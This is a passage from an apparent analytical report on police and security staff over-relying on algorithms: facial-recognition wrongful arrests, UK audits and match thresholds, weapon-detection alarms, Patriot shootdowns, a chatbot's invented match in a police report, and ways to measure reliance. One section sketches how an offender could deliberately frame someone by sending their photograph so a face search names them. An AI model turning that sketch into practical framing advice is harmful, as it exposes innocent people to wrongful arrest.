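West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but did not charge Lipps. They told MPR News that they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Lipps's lawsuit claims a West Fargo investigator considered her a suspect but declined to seek a warrant. It is rare to see two departments handle the same output, and here the outcomes differed because the detectives used it differently. One possible reason is that West Fargo knew which photograph it had searched for.

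### Fifteen known arrests

The latest public count of Americans wrongly arrested after a false face match is 15. The figure comes from the ACLU and appears in ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition*. The complaint's list of cases includes Dillon, Richardson and Lipps. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology, so it has a motive to look for cases, but police and prosecutors have dropped charges in many of them, and several appear in court records.

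The count of fifteen includes only cases that became public, and Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* rightly notes that it is not a national estimate. For a case to become public, someone has to learn that police used a face search, which a warrant or police report may not mention, and then find an interested lawyer or journalist. This can take years. According to the dates in Dillon's complaint, police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in August 2021 took more than three years to become public. Some of this year's cases will probably not appear in any count until the end of the decade.

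Even with a complete count of wrongful arrests, calculating a rate would require knowing how many searches American police run and how many lead to arrests. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be much more alarming out of a thousand than out of a million. The list also can't show which forces are careless. Detroit and Jacksonville each appear more than once, but that may be because lawyers and reporters know what to look for in places where one case has already made the news.

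Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that most of the known victims are people of colour and that Black people are the largest group. This could be because the software makes more false matches for them, but it could also reflect whom police search for and whose photographs are in the databases.

The count also depends on which cases qualify. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's cameras flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the officer suggested that someone at the state's licensing office might have helped him get it. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. The case is as clear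 an example of dismissing good evidence as any of the others, but the casino ran the search, and Dillon's complaint leaves Killinger out of its history of police errors.

### The man whose photographs an offender borrowed

In another Jacksonville case, the software seems to have correctly identified the man in two photographs, but he had not sent them. A sex offender copied the photographs from the Facebook page of a 38-year-old supermarket manager with two children and sent them through a dating app to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The sheriff's office ran them through the shared Florida database, got the manager's name and arrested him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of whom was a baby.

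These details come from Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, which retells a report by the Florida Trib, a news organisation. This single second-hand source contains some mistakes about other cases and gives no explanation from the sheriff's office for this arrest. If it is broadly accurate, the face search correctly identified the man in the pictures, but the police wanted to know who had sent them. A face search couldn't establish that, though records of the sender's account, such as the phone number or internet address behind it, could have helped.

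Nothing in the account suggests that the offender was thinking about facial recognition. People who lie about their identity on dating apps have long used other people's photographs, mostly to seem attractive or to hide. He may not have considered that police would search for the face, so the photograph seems to have worked as an attack on facial recognition by accident.

A deliberate version would require no technical skill or access to the software. The offender would choose someone whose photograph was in the police database, which in Florida includes about 25 million driving licence pictures. Ideally, the person would live nearby and be about the right age. The offender would also need a crime in which the picture was the main lead, and a police force that would act on the match before finding out who controlled the account.

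The earlier formula for attacks, *a* × *r*, still applies if *a* is the chance that the search finds the person in the photograph and *r* is the chance that police then take that person for the offender. Most attacks need the algorithm to make a mistake, so they get harder as it improves, but this one gets easier because it relies on the algorithm being right. When the search is very accurate, *a* is close to 1, and the only remaining protection is a detective asking where the photograph came from.

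The fake card in the Lipps case raises the same possibility. If the thief had put Lipps's picture on it, the face search was correct and the police drew the wrong conclusion from it. Zibolski's explanation doesn't rule this out. People who make fake cards need a face to put on them, and they have an obvious reason to prefer someone else's.

### A crisp packet and a missed gun

Software that scans camera footage for weapons has both missed weapons and raised false alarms. In October 2025, such software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's empty crisp packet for a gun. Police arrived with their weapons drawn, then handcuffed and searched him before they discovered the mistake.

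According to the school, the district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it because they could see there was no weapon. The principal didn't know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for more officers. Omnilert, which sells the software, said the software had worked as intended by passing a possible threat to people for review. That fairly describes the software's part, but a school that buys it also needs a way to make sure that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

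The police had a report of an armed student from someone at the school and could not see the picture themselves, so it would be an exaggeration to say they over-relied on the algorithm. When an alert passes through two or three people, the last of them may not know that it came from software.

Nine months earlier, a 17-year-old had taken a pistol into Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria before killing himself. The school also used Omnilert's software, which did not detect the gun. The school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras for the software to get a good enough view of the weapon. The system raised an alarm later, when armed police arrived.

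The software missed the gun, but there is no public evidence that staff made an error of omission. Such an error would mean that someone relaxed because the cameras raised no alert, for example by giving up bag searches or walking past a boy who was behaving strangely. The school might have had the same security without the cameras, in which case the software only failed to help. A fairer criticism is that a system that needs a clear view of a gun cannot detect one in a pocket, and parents who hear that a school has AI weapon detection may not realise this.

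### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

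Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the first loss and found that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

The sky was full of friendly planes, but the Patriot crew had little time to use this contrary evidence and believed that they were the target. Waiting could have killed them. It seems unfair to blame them for overreliance when they had been given almost no means of checking. The people who decided how the batteries would operate are more responsible. A 2005 US Defense Science Board review concluded that Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

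That arrangement made sense for the attack the designers expected, in which many missiles would arrive at once. In 2003 there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so even a small misclassification rate was likely to result in a strike on a friendly aircraft. Baggage screeners face the same problem, but their false alarms delay a passenger by only a few minutes.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and did not believe their system when they should have. A navy or army that learned from only one of the Patriot and Vincennes cases would teach its crews either to doubt the system or to believe it.

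### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report described trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place. A quick check of a fixture list would have revealed the error.

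The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament that his force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to them to correct this. The false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a language-model assistant, and he said he had believed it came from an ordinary web search. The home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired within days.

The match that Copilot invented got a lot of attention, but it probably didn't cause the ban. The police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that the force had looked for material to support a decision it already favoured. This resembles selective following more than blind deference. Somebody might well have checked the invented match if it had shown Maccabi's supporters behaving perfectly.

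The harm is also harder to measure than a night in jail. The supporters missed a match they might have missed anyway, and the force lost its chief constable and much public trust, especially among Jewish residents. Still, a chatbot's false statement entered an official document, got past the senior officers who relied on it, and informed a public decision. The force took weeks to trace the statement, partly because nobody had recorded its source.

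### What would have happened without the algorithm

Without the software, the particular victims in these cases would often have escaped harm, but someone else might have been harmed instead. Nobody in Jacksonville Beach would have thought of a crab fisherman in Fort Myers if a search hadn't produced his name. But police were arresting the wrong people on the word of mistaken witnesses long before they had facial recognition. Without a face search, the investigator might have dropped the case, found the right man or arrested a different innocent one. It is impossible to tell from the court files which of these would have happened.

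Case reports also omit most cases in which police caught the error. Nobody sues when a detective notices that the tattoos are wrong and discards a false match. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps is public only because Fargo made the opposite decision. The list of fifteen names therefore can't show whether there are fifty such decisions for every wrongful arrest or hardly any.

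## Audits and surveys of systems in use

Court cases show what can go wrong after a false match, but not how often police check their matches properly. Auditors and inspectors can examine a force's everyday work, including searches that produced no leads. In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported on how police there use retrospective facial recognition.

### What the inspectors found

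Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The forces ranged from the Metropolitan Police in London to much smaller ones such as Dorset and Gwent. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the notice in which the inspectorate HMICFRS announced its report, calls face searches a valuable tool when police use them appropriately. But the inspectorate also found that safeguards varied considerably between forces.

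Experienced investigators generally knew that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match with evidence from outside the search. Some less experienced investigators didn't know this, and they were also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Most of the existing training is for the operators who run the searches, but the investigators who receive the results decide whether to arrest someone.

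Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the technology. This is official evidence that overreliance happens in British policing, but it gives little idea of how common it is. Three such cases would be more alarming among 30 files than among 3,000. Inspectors would also find overreliance easier to spot when it led to the wrong person, because there is little reason to reopen a file if an officer ignored contrary evidence but happened to arrest the right man.

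In the passages LBC quotes, the inspectors say that some investigators didn't know that results were intelligence rather than evidence. The campaign group Big Brother Watch describes the findings more strongly, saying that some officers treated the software's "probability scoring" as entirely accurate. The group also makes the common mistake of calling a similarity score a probability.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face search records, and most could not show that they had. By LBC's account of figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, the returns looked like this:

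| Audit return | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

These add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, excluding specialist bodies such as the British Transport Police. Only 12 of them, or 28%, showed that they had done the required audit. Some of the 22 may have done it without filling in the form, but an unreported audit is of little use to anyone outside the force.

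A force that follows the rule and audits 1% of its searches may still learn little. Several forces made fewer than a thousand search requests in the year to March 2026, while two made more than 25,000. Suppose officers over-rely on the result in 1% of searches, and an auditor can always recognise this from the record. A force with 800 searches would audit eight and have about an 8% chance of finding at least one case. A force with 25,000 would audit 250 and have about a 92% chance. A small force could therefore audit its searches every year for a decade without finding a case.

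British police now make more than 300,000 face search requests a year, but forces also generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance. The same inspectorate had urged them in 2025 to search more. That might still have been good advice, because a search is quick and a single match can solve a serious crime. But without a record of what happened after each match, a chief constable can't tell whether the force should search more often or more carefully.

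### What the database's users know

At the same time as the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible. Biometric Update reports that roughly a third were wrong or unsure about whether a face match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, which it does not. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

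The one-third figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points if the 779 respondents had been a random sample. But users who answer a survey about facial recognition may be more interested in it than other users, or have more complaints. Nobody knows which, so the margin for the whole group is wider than three points.

A wrong answer about the law is also different from overreliance. An officer who thinks a match counts as evidence might still look for an alibi out of habit, and one who knows the rule might ignore it on a busy night. The survey is still worrying because it covered people with access to the database, who have had more training than most investigators. Investigators would probably do no better on the same question.

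The public seems to think officer training matters. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes research on police use of facial recognition in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In that research, 35% of people named proper officer training among the top factors in regulating the technology's use by police, second only to accuracy at 53%.

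### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police handling of the national database's match threshold shows how a whole organisation can come to depend on an algorithm's output. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, searching for them among about 180,000 police custody images. The right person was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, without a threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

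The problems arose in searches where the right person was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was far higher for Black and Asian subjects than for white ones. Among Black subjects, the gap between women (9.9%) and men (0.4%) was even larger. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the database. This rate also varied by race, from 98% for Asian subjects to 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. The police setting returned the right person in over 99% of searches, so it must have been below 0.9.

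Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Biometric Update, summarising the inspection, dates both the council's announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024, but in either account the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

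Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access* quotes police documents showing that the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Techdirt argues that the police chose quantity over quality. That may be right, but the figures alone don't prove it, because they include both correct and false matches.

If the new threshold was 0.9 and real images were as good as the test photographs, the right person would have been in the database in about 15% of searches, since 14% of searches returned someone and the algorithm finds about 92% of people who are in the database. At the old setting, 56 of every 100 searches returned results. Nearly all of the 15 searches for people in the database would have returned the right person, and the other 41 would have returned only wrong people. On these assumptions, the higher threshold removed many false leads and about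 one correct one per 100 searches.

The size of the real database makes so many false leads more plausible. It holds 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike. The test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches at 0.9, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300. If false matches rose in proportion to the size of the database, up to 8% of searches for people who aren't in it could return one. This is a rough upper limit, not an estimate.

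The opposite assumption is that real images are much worse than the test photographs. A blurred still from a shop camera might score only 0.85 even for the right person, so the higher threshold would have removed many correct matches too. The truth is probably between these two assumptions. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that police in Scotland got a positive match or lead from 57 of 3,813 searches of the same database, or 1.5%. If forces in England and Wales had a similar rate, most of their potential matches produced no useful lead. But the Scottish figure may count only matches that a person had confirmed, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for England and Wales.

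The police had reasonable arguments for going back to the earlier threshold. A missed match can leave a rapist or burglar free to offend again, and a count of false matches doesn't include that harm. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. The main defence in the Home Office's *Summary* is that two people review every potential match, so the algorithm alone never makes someone a suspect.

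That defence depends on the human check, but the scientists tested only the algorithm and left it to others to find out whether reviewers correct the bias. Suppose that reviewers wrongly accept one in ten false matches, whatever the person's ethnicity. At the 0.8 threshold, review would then cut false matches from 5.5% to 0.55% of searches for Black subjects and from 0.04% to 0.004% for white subjects. Far fewer innocent people would become suspects, but the rate for Black people would still be about 140 times the rate for white people. To remove the bias, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches of Black people than of white people, and nothing in the inspection suggests that they are.

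This kind of dependence differs from a detective believing a wrong match. Forces had got used to a system that returned somebody more than half the time, and they felt it as a loss when that stopped. They may have been right, but they couldn't have known, because they lacked good records of how many of the old leads had led to the right person. It would have been better to rerun the images from a few hundred solved cases at both settings and count how many correct matches were lost at the higher one. That would have taken a few days and might have shown they were right.

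The regulator also took more than a year to find out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), published in December, its deputy commissioner says the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before. She calls this disappointing because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police. An outside auditor can miss even a known fault in an algorithm if nobody mentions it.

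The long-term solution is a new algorithm from the company Idemia. According to the Home Office, police can use it at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. LBC reports that it was still being tested when the inspectors published their findings, and that the inspectors want a national system in place by December 2027.

### Why the inspectors couldn't link bias to arrests

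The inspectors couldn't establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. But Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that one force has conceded that an arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology.

It is hard to attribute a single wrongful arrest to bias, partly because bias is a difference in error rates, and even an unbiased algorithm would sometimes match a photo to the wrong Black woman. An inspector could, however, check whether a particular false match would have disappeared at the higher threshold. If so, the decision to lower the threshold contributed to the arrest. The inspector would need the original image or the score it received, and a way to identify wrongful arrests that began with a face search.

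Data protection can make police image searches harder to audit. Police are supposed to delete the images they search with once they no longer need them. This protects people's privacy, but inspectors need the images to run the searches again. Keeping the score and candidate list for longer than the image would solve part of this problem, as would keeping the image whenever someone disputes an arrest.

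### What data protection auditors look for

The ICO has also been auditing police forces, with their consent. Its *Facial recognition in policing* (August 2026) reports that, across five audits, forces generally had a lawful basis for using facial recognition and took care to limit the data they used in live deployments, but needed to make significant improvements. The auditors made 107 recommendations. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the forces accepted 93 fully and the rest in part.

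Greater Manchester Police, one of the largest forces in the country, did worst. The auditors gave its retrospective searches only "limited" assurance because the force had no policy for using the national database and hadn't defined who was responsible for what. If nobody has decided who must check a match, an operator and an investigator can each reasonably assume that the other has done it.

A later audit of the Metropolitan Police produced 29 recommendations, 18 of them about retrospective facial recognition searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. All three urgent recommendations concerned those searches, although live facial recognition gets most of the public attention. The force also didn't officially record who had completed its training on the live system. The auditors still rated both systems "reasonable"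 overall.

Readers can learn little about reliance from these ratings, because a data protection auditor checks whether a force has a lawful reason to hold people's images, how long it keeps them and who can see them. An officer could meet all of these requirements and still rely on a false match to arrest a man who was at work a hundred miles away at the time of the crime. Computer Weekly points out that the published summary for South Wales and Gwent gave each recommendation's priority and the type of facial recognition it concerned, but not the recommended action, so readers can't tell whether any of the recommendations was about checking matches.

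### Eight wrong alerts

Police often describe the accuracy of live facial recognition in terms of faces scanned, which makes almost any error rate look tiny. Police in Western Australia scanned 905,117 faces in a trial, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software. Suppose that a trial of that size produced 209 alerts, and that eight of them were wrong. There are then two ways to express the same eight errors:

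- 8 ÷ 905,117 = 0.0009% of faces scanned;
- 8 ÷ 209 = 3.8% of alerts.

An officer who has just received an alert needs the second number, the chance that the system has flagged the wrong person, which is about one in 26. If she had read that the error rate was 0.0009%, she might think that chance was one in 113,000 and treat the man's passport as a forgery.

The first number does give a rough idea of the chance that an innocent passer-by will be wrongly flagged, so it is useful to anyone deciding whether to put cameras on a shopping street. But it is a mistake to use it when deciding how to treat a person who has already triggered an alert.

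As in baggage screening, the share of wrong alerts depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose the police move the same cameras to a street with as many people but only a tenth as many wanted ones. There would still be about eight wrong alerts, but only about 20 correct ones instead of 201. About 29% of alerts would then be wrong, even though the error rate per face would be the same. An officer who had learned to trust the system at the first site would rely on it far too much at the second.

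Essex Police reported only one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's account of the ICO audits. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the force later paused its live system after academics found it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. Both findings can be true, because a system can make almost no false matches and still treat groups differently, for example by spotting wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people. One false match, or even eight, is also far too few for a comparison between groups.

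### Gunshot alerts and crime forecasts

An algorithm is harder to audit when nobody can find out whether it was right. ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that officers had found evidence of a gun crime in only about 9% of roughly 50,000 responses to its alerts. The other 91% were not necessarily false alarms, since someone may have fired a gun and driven off before the police arrived, leaving no casing or witness. The sound could also have been a firework, and officers who find an empty street usually can't tell which it was.

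The inspector general also found that some officers had cited the number of past alerts in an area when they explained why they stopped or searched somebody. The alerts therefore influenced how officers treated people even when the system hadn't just reported a shot. If many of those alerts were false, they went on affecting everyone who lived in the neighbourhood. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024. New York's comptroller found in the same year that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months his office sampled, but the city's police kept using the system.

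Software that predicts where crime will happen has a related problem, because it learns from recorded crime rather than from all crime committed. The Newsbomb article *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην αστυνόμευση ενδέχεται να ενισχύσει τις κοινωνικές ανισότητες* describes a study in which the sociologist Sarah Brayne observed how Los Angeles police used data. She found that police are more likely to notice and record incidents in public places. Drug sales on a street corner are therefore more likely to be counted in a neighbourhood's crime figures than sales from a flat.

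Suppose 100 drug offences happen every month in each of two districts, but police patrol the first twice as heavily. They record 20 offences in the first and 10 in the second. From these records, the software estimates that the first district has twice as much drug crime and recommends patrolling it twice as heavily. Next month the police again record 20 and 10, as the software predicted.

If police recorded offences only in the places where prediction software sent them, an auditor who compared the predictions with the recorded offences would find the software perfectly accurate, even if it missed crime elsewhere. The problem is smaller for burglary or car theft, because victims report those crimes wherever they live. An auditor could also check the predictions against a survey that asks residents which crimes they have experienced, since the survey doesn't depend on where the police patrol.

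The best-known audit is from 2023, when The Markup, an American news organisation, checked 23,631 predictions that software from the company Geolitica had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime reported later. Salon's *AI is automating injustice in American policing* (2026) still uses Geolitica as an example of the dangers of predictive policing, but the company closed at the end of 2023, and Los Angeles had dropped its software in 2020.

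Bad predictions don't necessarily lead to overreliance. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that he didn't think his department had used the predictions much, if at all. The software may have wasted taxpayers' money, but by his account it misled no officers. An audit of the software's predictions can't show how officers use them. That requires comparing the predictions with where patrols went.

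### Reports that software drafts

Some American police now use software that drafts their reports. Axon's Draft One, for instance, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a written account, which the officer is supposed to read, correct and sign. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Axon had designed the software not to keep the original draft after the officer had finished with it.

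An auditor would need the software's draft to compare with the signed report and see whether the officer had corrected anything. If an officer signs 50 drafts in a row without changing a word, either the software is very accurate or the officer isn't reading them. A supervisor could find out which by listening to a few of the recordings. Without the drafts, a supervisor can't use the signed reports to distinguish a careful officer who corrected ten errors from a careless one whose draft happened to contain none.

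If a police report says that a suspect reached for his waistband, a defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer remembered this or whether the drafting software wrote it and the officer didn't object. The body-camera recording may settle what somebody said, but it won't always show what the officer saw. California has since passed a law that requires police to keep the software's first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

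### Checks that leave no trace

Auditors struggle to tell how often officers relied on an algorithm alone when officers don't record their other checks. Suppose an auditor reviews 100 arrests that followed a face match. In 60 of the files, an officer has noted some independent evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the scene. The other 40 files contain no such note. The officers in those cases may have made no further enquiries, or made some without recording them, so the auditor can conclude only that between 0 and 40 of the arrests rested on the match alone.

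The error can go the other way too. An officer may have decided to arrest the suspect based on the match and found the phone record a week later. The file then looks fine because it contains both pieces of evidence, even though the officer had only the match when making the decision. An auditor can only detect this if the notes include times.

If police forces record only the matches they act on, auditors see the failures of human review but few of its successes. For example, an operator who correctly rejects all eight candidates from a search may leave no record except a search with no result. The missing records could make reviewers look worse than they are. They also hide operators who never reject a match, because auditors have no normal rejection rate to compare them with.

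Big Brother Watch warns that when forces don't log their searches, someone can become a suspect without any record of why. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, connects police reliance on AI with agnotology, the study of how ignorance arises and persists. Missing records are a fairly ordinary example. A force can remain ignorant of its mistakes without anyone hiding them, because writing down a check takes five minutes and nobody asks to see the record.

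The inspectors want the National Police Chiefs' Council to set requirements by the end of 2027 for the information that forces collect on their face searches and the outcomes. They singled out West Yorkshire's software for managing and analysing these searches as a good example. The value of such records will depend largely on what officers have to enter. A busy officer can tick a box marked "corroborated" without having checked anything. A note that she rang the suspect's employer at three o'clock and learned that he was on shift is harder to invent, and an auditor can check it with the employer.

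## How reliance is measured and what reduces it

To find out whether its staff rely too much on an algorithm, a police force will probably start by counting how often they agree with it. The count is easy to make but hard to interpret, because staff should agree with the algorithm whenever it is right. If it is right in 90% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 90% of the time.

Prison officials in Catalonia use the RisCanvi system to rate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, and that only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures may reflect overreliance, but they don't establish it. The 3.2% covers all prisoners, including those rated low-risk, about whom the system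 may usually be right. It also doesn't show what officials would have decided without the system.

Asking people how much they rely on a system isn't much better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice.

### Two better measures

A better method is to record someone's answer before they see the algorithm's output and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases where the first answer matched the output, because it is unclear whether the person relied on the algorithm or thought the same anyway. If the question is whether two photographs show the same person, either the first answer or the algorithm's output must be right in each remaining case.

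Researchers can then calculate two rates, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, calls relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are adoption and resistance:

- adoption = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ cases in which the person started wrong and the advice was correct;
- resistance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases in which the person started right and the advice was wrong.

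Two hypothetical reviewers, Anna and Ben, each judge the same 100 pairs of faces. The algorithm judges 90 pairs correctly and 10 incorrectly. Each reviewer's first answers are wrong for 18 of those 90 pairs and right for 8 of those 10. Neither reviewer changes an answer that matches the algorithm's.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 80 | 80 |
| Switched to correct advice (out of 18) | 15 | 10 |
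| Adoption | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Held firm against wrong advice (out of 8) | 2 | 7 |
| Resistance | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Right after seeing the advice | 89 | 89 |
| Final answers that agree with the algorithm | 95 | 85 |

Anna's accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, which might reasonably please a manager, but the algorithm alone would have scored 90%. She corrects 15 of her own wrong answers but gives up six right ones, for a net gain of nine. She catches only two of the algorithm's ten errors.

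Ben also scores 89, but he is right in seven of the ten cases where the algorithm is wrong, while Anna is right in two. This difference matters most if somebody can make the algorithm fail. Working alone, either would be right 80% of the time. If Anna's habits stayed the same, she would do better without the algorithm once it was wrong in more than about 22% of cases.

These measures need many errors to be precise. Anna's resistance rate is based on eight cases, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. If one alert in 208 is false, as with the Metropolitan Police's live system, an officer would have to handle more than 10,000 alerts to see 50 false ones. Asking people to commit to a first answer may also make them defend it more stubbornly. The review of measures finds little research on whether researchers agree on them or whether they hold up across fields.

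### Skill at comparing and readiness to say "match"

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell cases apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before saying "match" (the criterion). Two reviewers comparing faces might both have a sensitivity of 2. One with a criterion of 0 would confirm 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones. The other, with a criterion of −0.5, would confirm 93% of true matches and 31% of false ones. The second reviewer would wrongly implicate about twice as many people, even though both are equally good at comparing faces.

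The same method can measure sensitivity, or how well someone tells good advice from bad. Anna switches to correct advice 83% of the time and to wrong advice 75% of the time, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.3. Ben's rates are 56% and 13%, and his sensitivity is about 1.3. Anna's high adoption rate therefore comes mostly from her readiness to switch, whether the advice is right or wrong.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an algorithm can change people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their accuracy. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people got help from GPT-4, a language model, whose output was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. The criterion was about 1.16 for people without AI, and seeing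 a recommendation lowered it by between 0.19 and 0.34.

People were still reluctant to say yes, but less so. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. In a criminal investigation, a lower standard means more false accusations. Benk and Miller also say that experts were as susceptible as novices, but their participants were all lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task.

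Baggage screening needs a slightly different measure of sensitivity, because the usual formula assumes that harmless and dangerous bags vary equally in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite recent studies in which a measure that allows dangerous bags to vary more worked better when the frequency of threats changed. An airport that used the usual formula to compare screeners' results in training, where threats are common, with their results at work could mistake a change in caution for a change in skill.

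### Deciding before seeing the output

Trials of remedies for overreliance have mostly tested members of the public and occasionally doctors, so there is little direct evidence on security staff. The most obvious remedy is to make people decide for themselves before they see the algorithm's output.

Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and judge whether three defendants were probably guilty. A supposed AI system agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others judged first.

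In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The people who judged first then saw the assessment too, and both groups had to confirm or change their answers. After this step, 43% of those who judged first were right, compared with 34% of the other group. Most of the benefit of judging first therefore disappeared once people saw the wrong assessment, and the remaining difference was not significant.

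Only 25 of the 150 people fully accepted the AI's error, but another 67 ended up choosing the middle option, a medium probability of guilt. In a police search, this doubt could still do harm, because a reviewer who moves from "no" to "maybe" may keep an innocent man on the list of suspects.

In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of those who saw its assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. Judging first is a disadvantage here only if that judgement is final, since those people hadn't yet seen the AI's correct advice. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing an AI's wrong suggestion did better than those who saw it first, though they still followed some of the wrong suggestions. In *First Impressions*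 (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries before the reviews.

Having reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's result adds one judgement to each case. A passport officer could easily compare the traveller with the photograph before the software's result appears. A reviewer in a database search can't do this, because there is nobody to compare with the suspect until the algorithm returns candidates.

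An attacker who knows about the rule can still mislead a reviewer who abandons a correct first answer. A force could guard against this by sending a case to a colleague whenever a reviewer changes a first answer to match the algorithm. The attacker would then need an image that fooled the reviewer from the start, as a good morph can.

### Hiding scores, shuffling candidates and withholding case details

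Random scores and list positions influenced people in experiments, which suggests that reviewers should see less information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the algorithm's scores, showing candidates in random order, and keeping biographical details from the person comparing the faces. A milder option is to show reviewers the scores after they record a decision, and to document any change. Stewart and Kukucka did not test these remedies.

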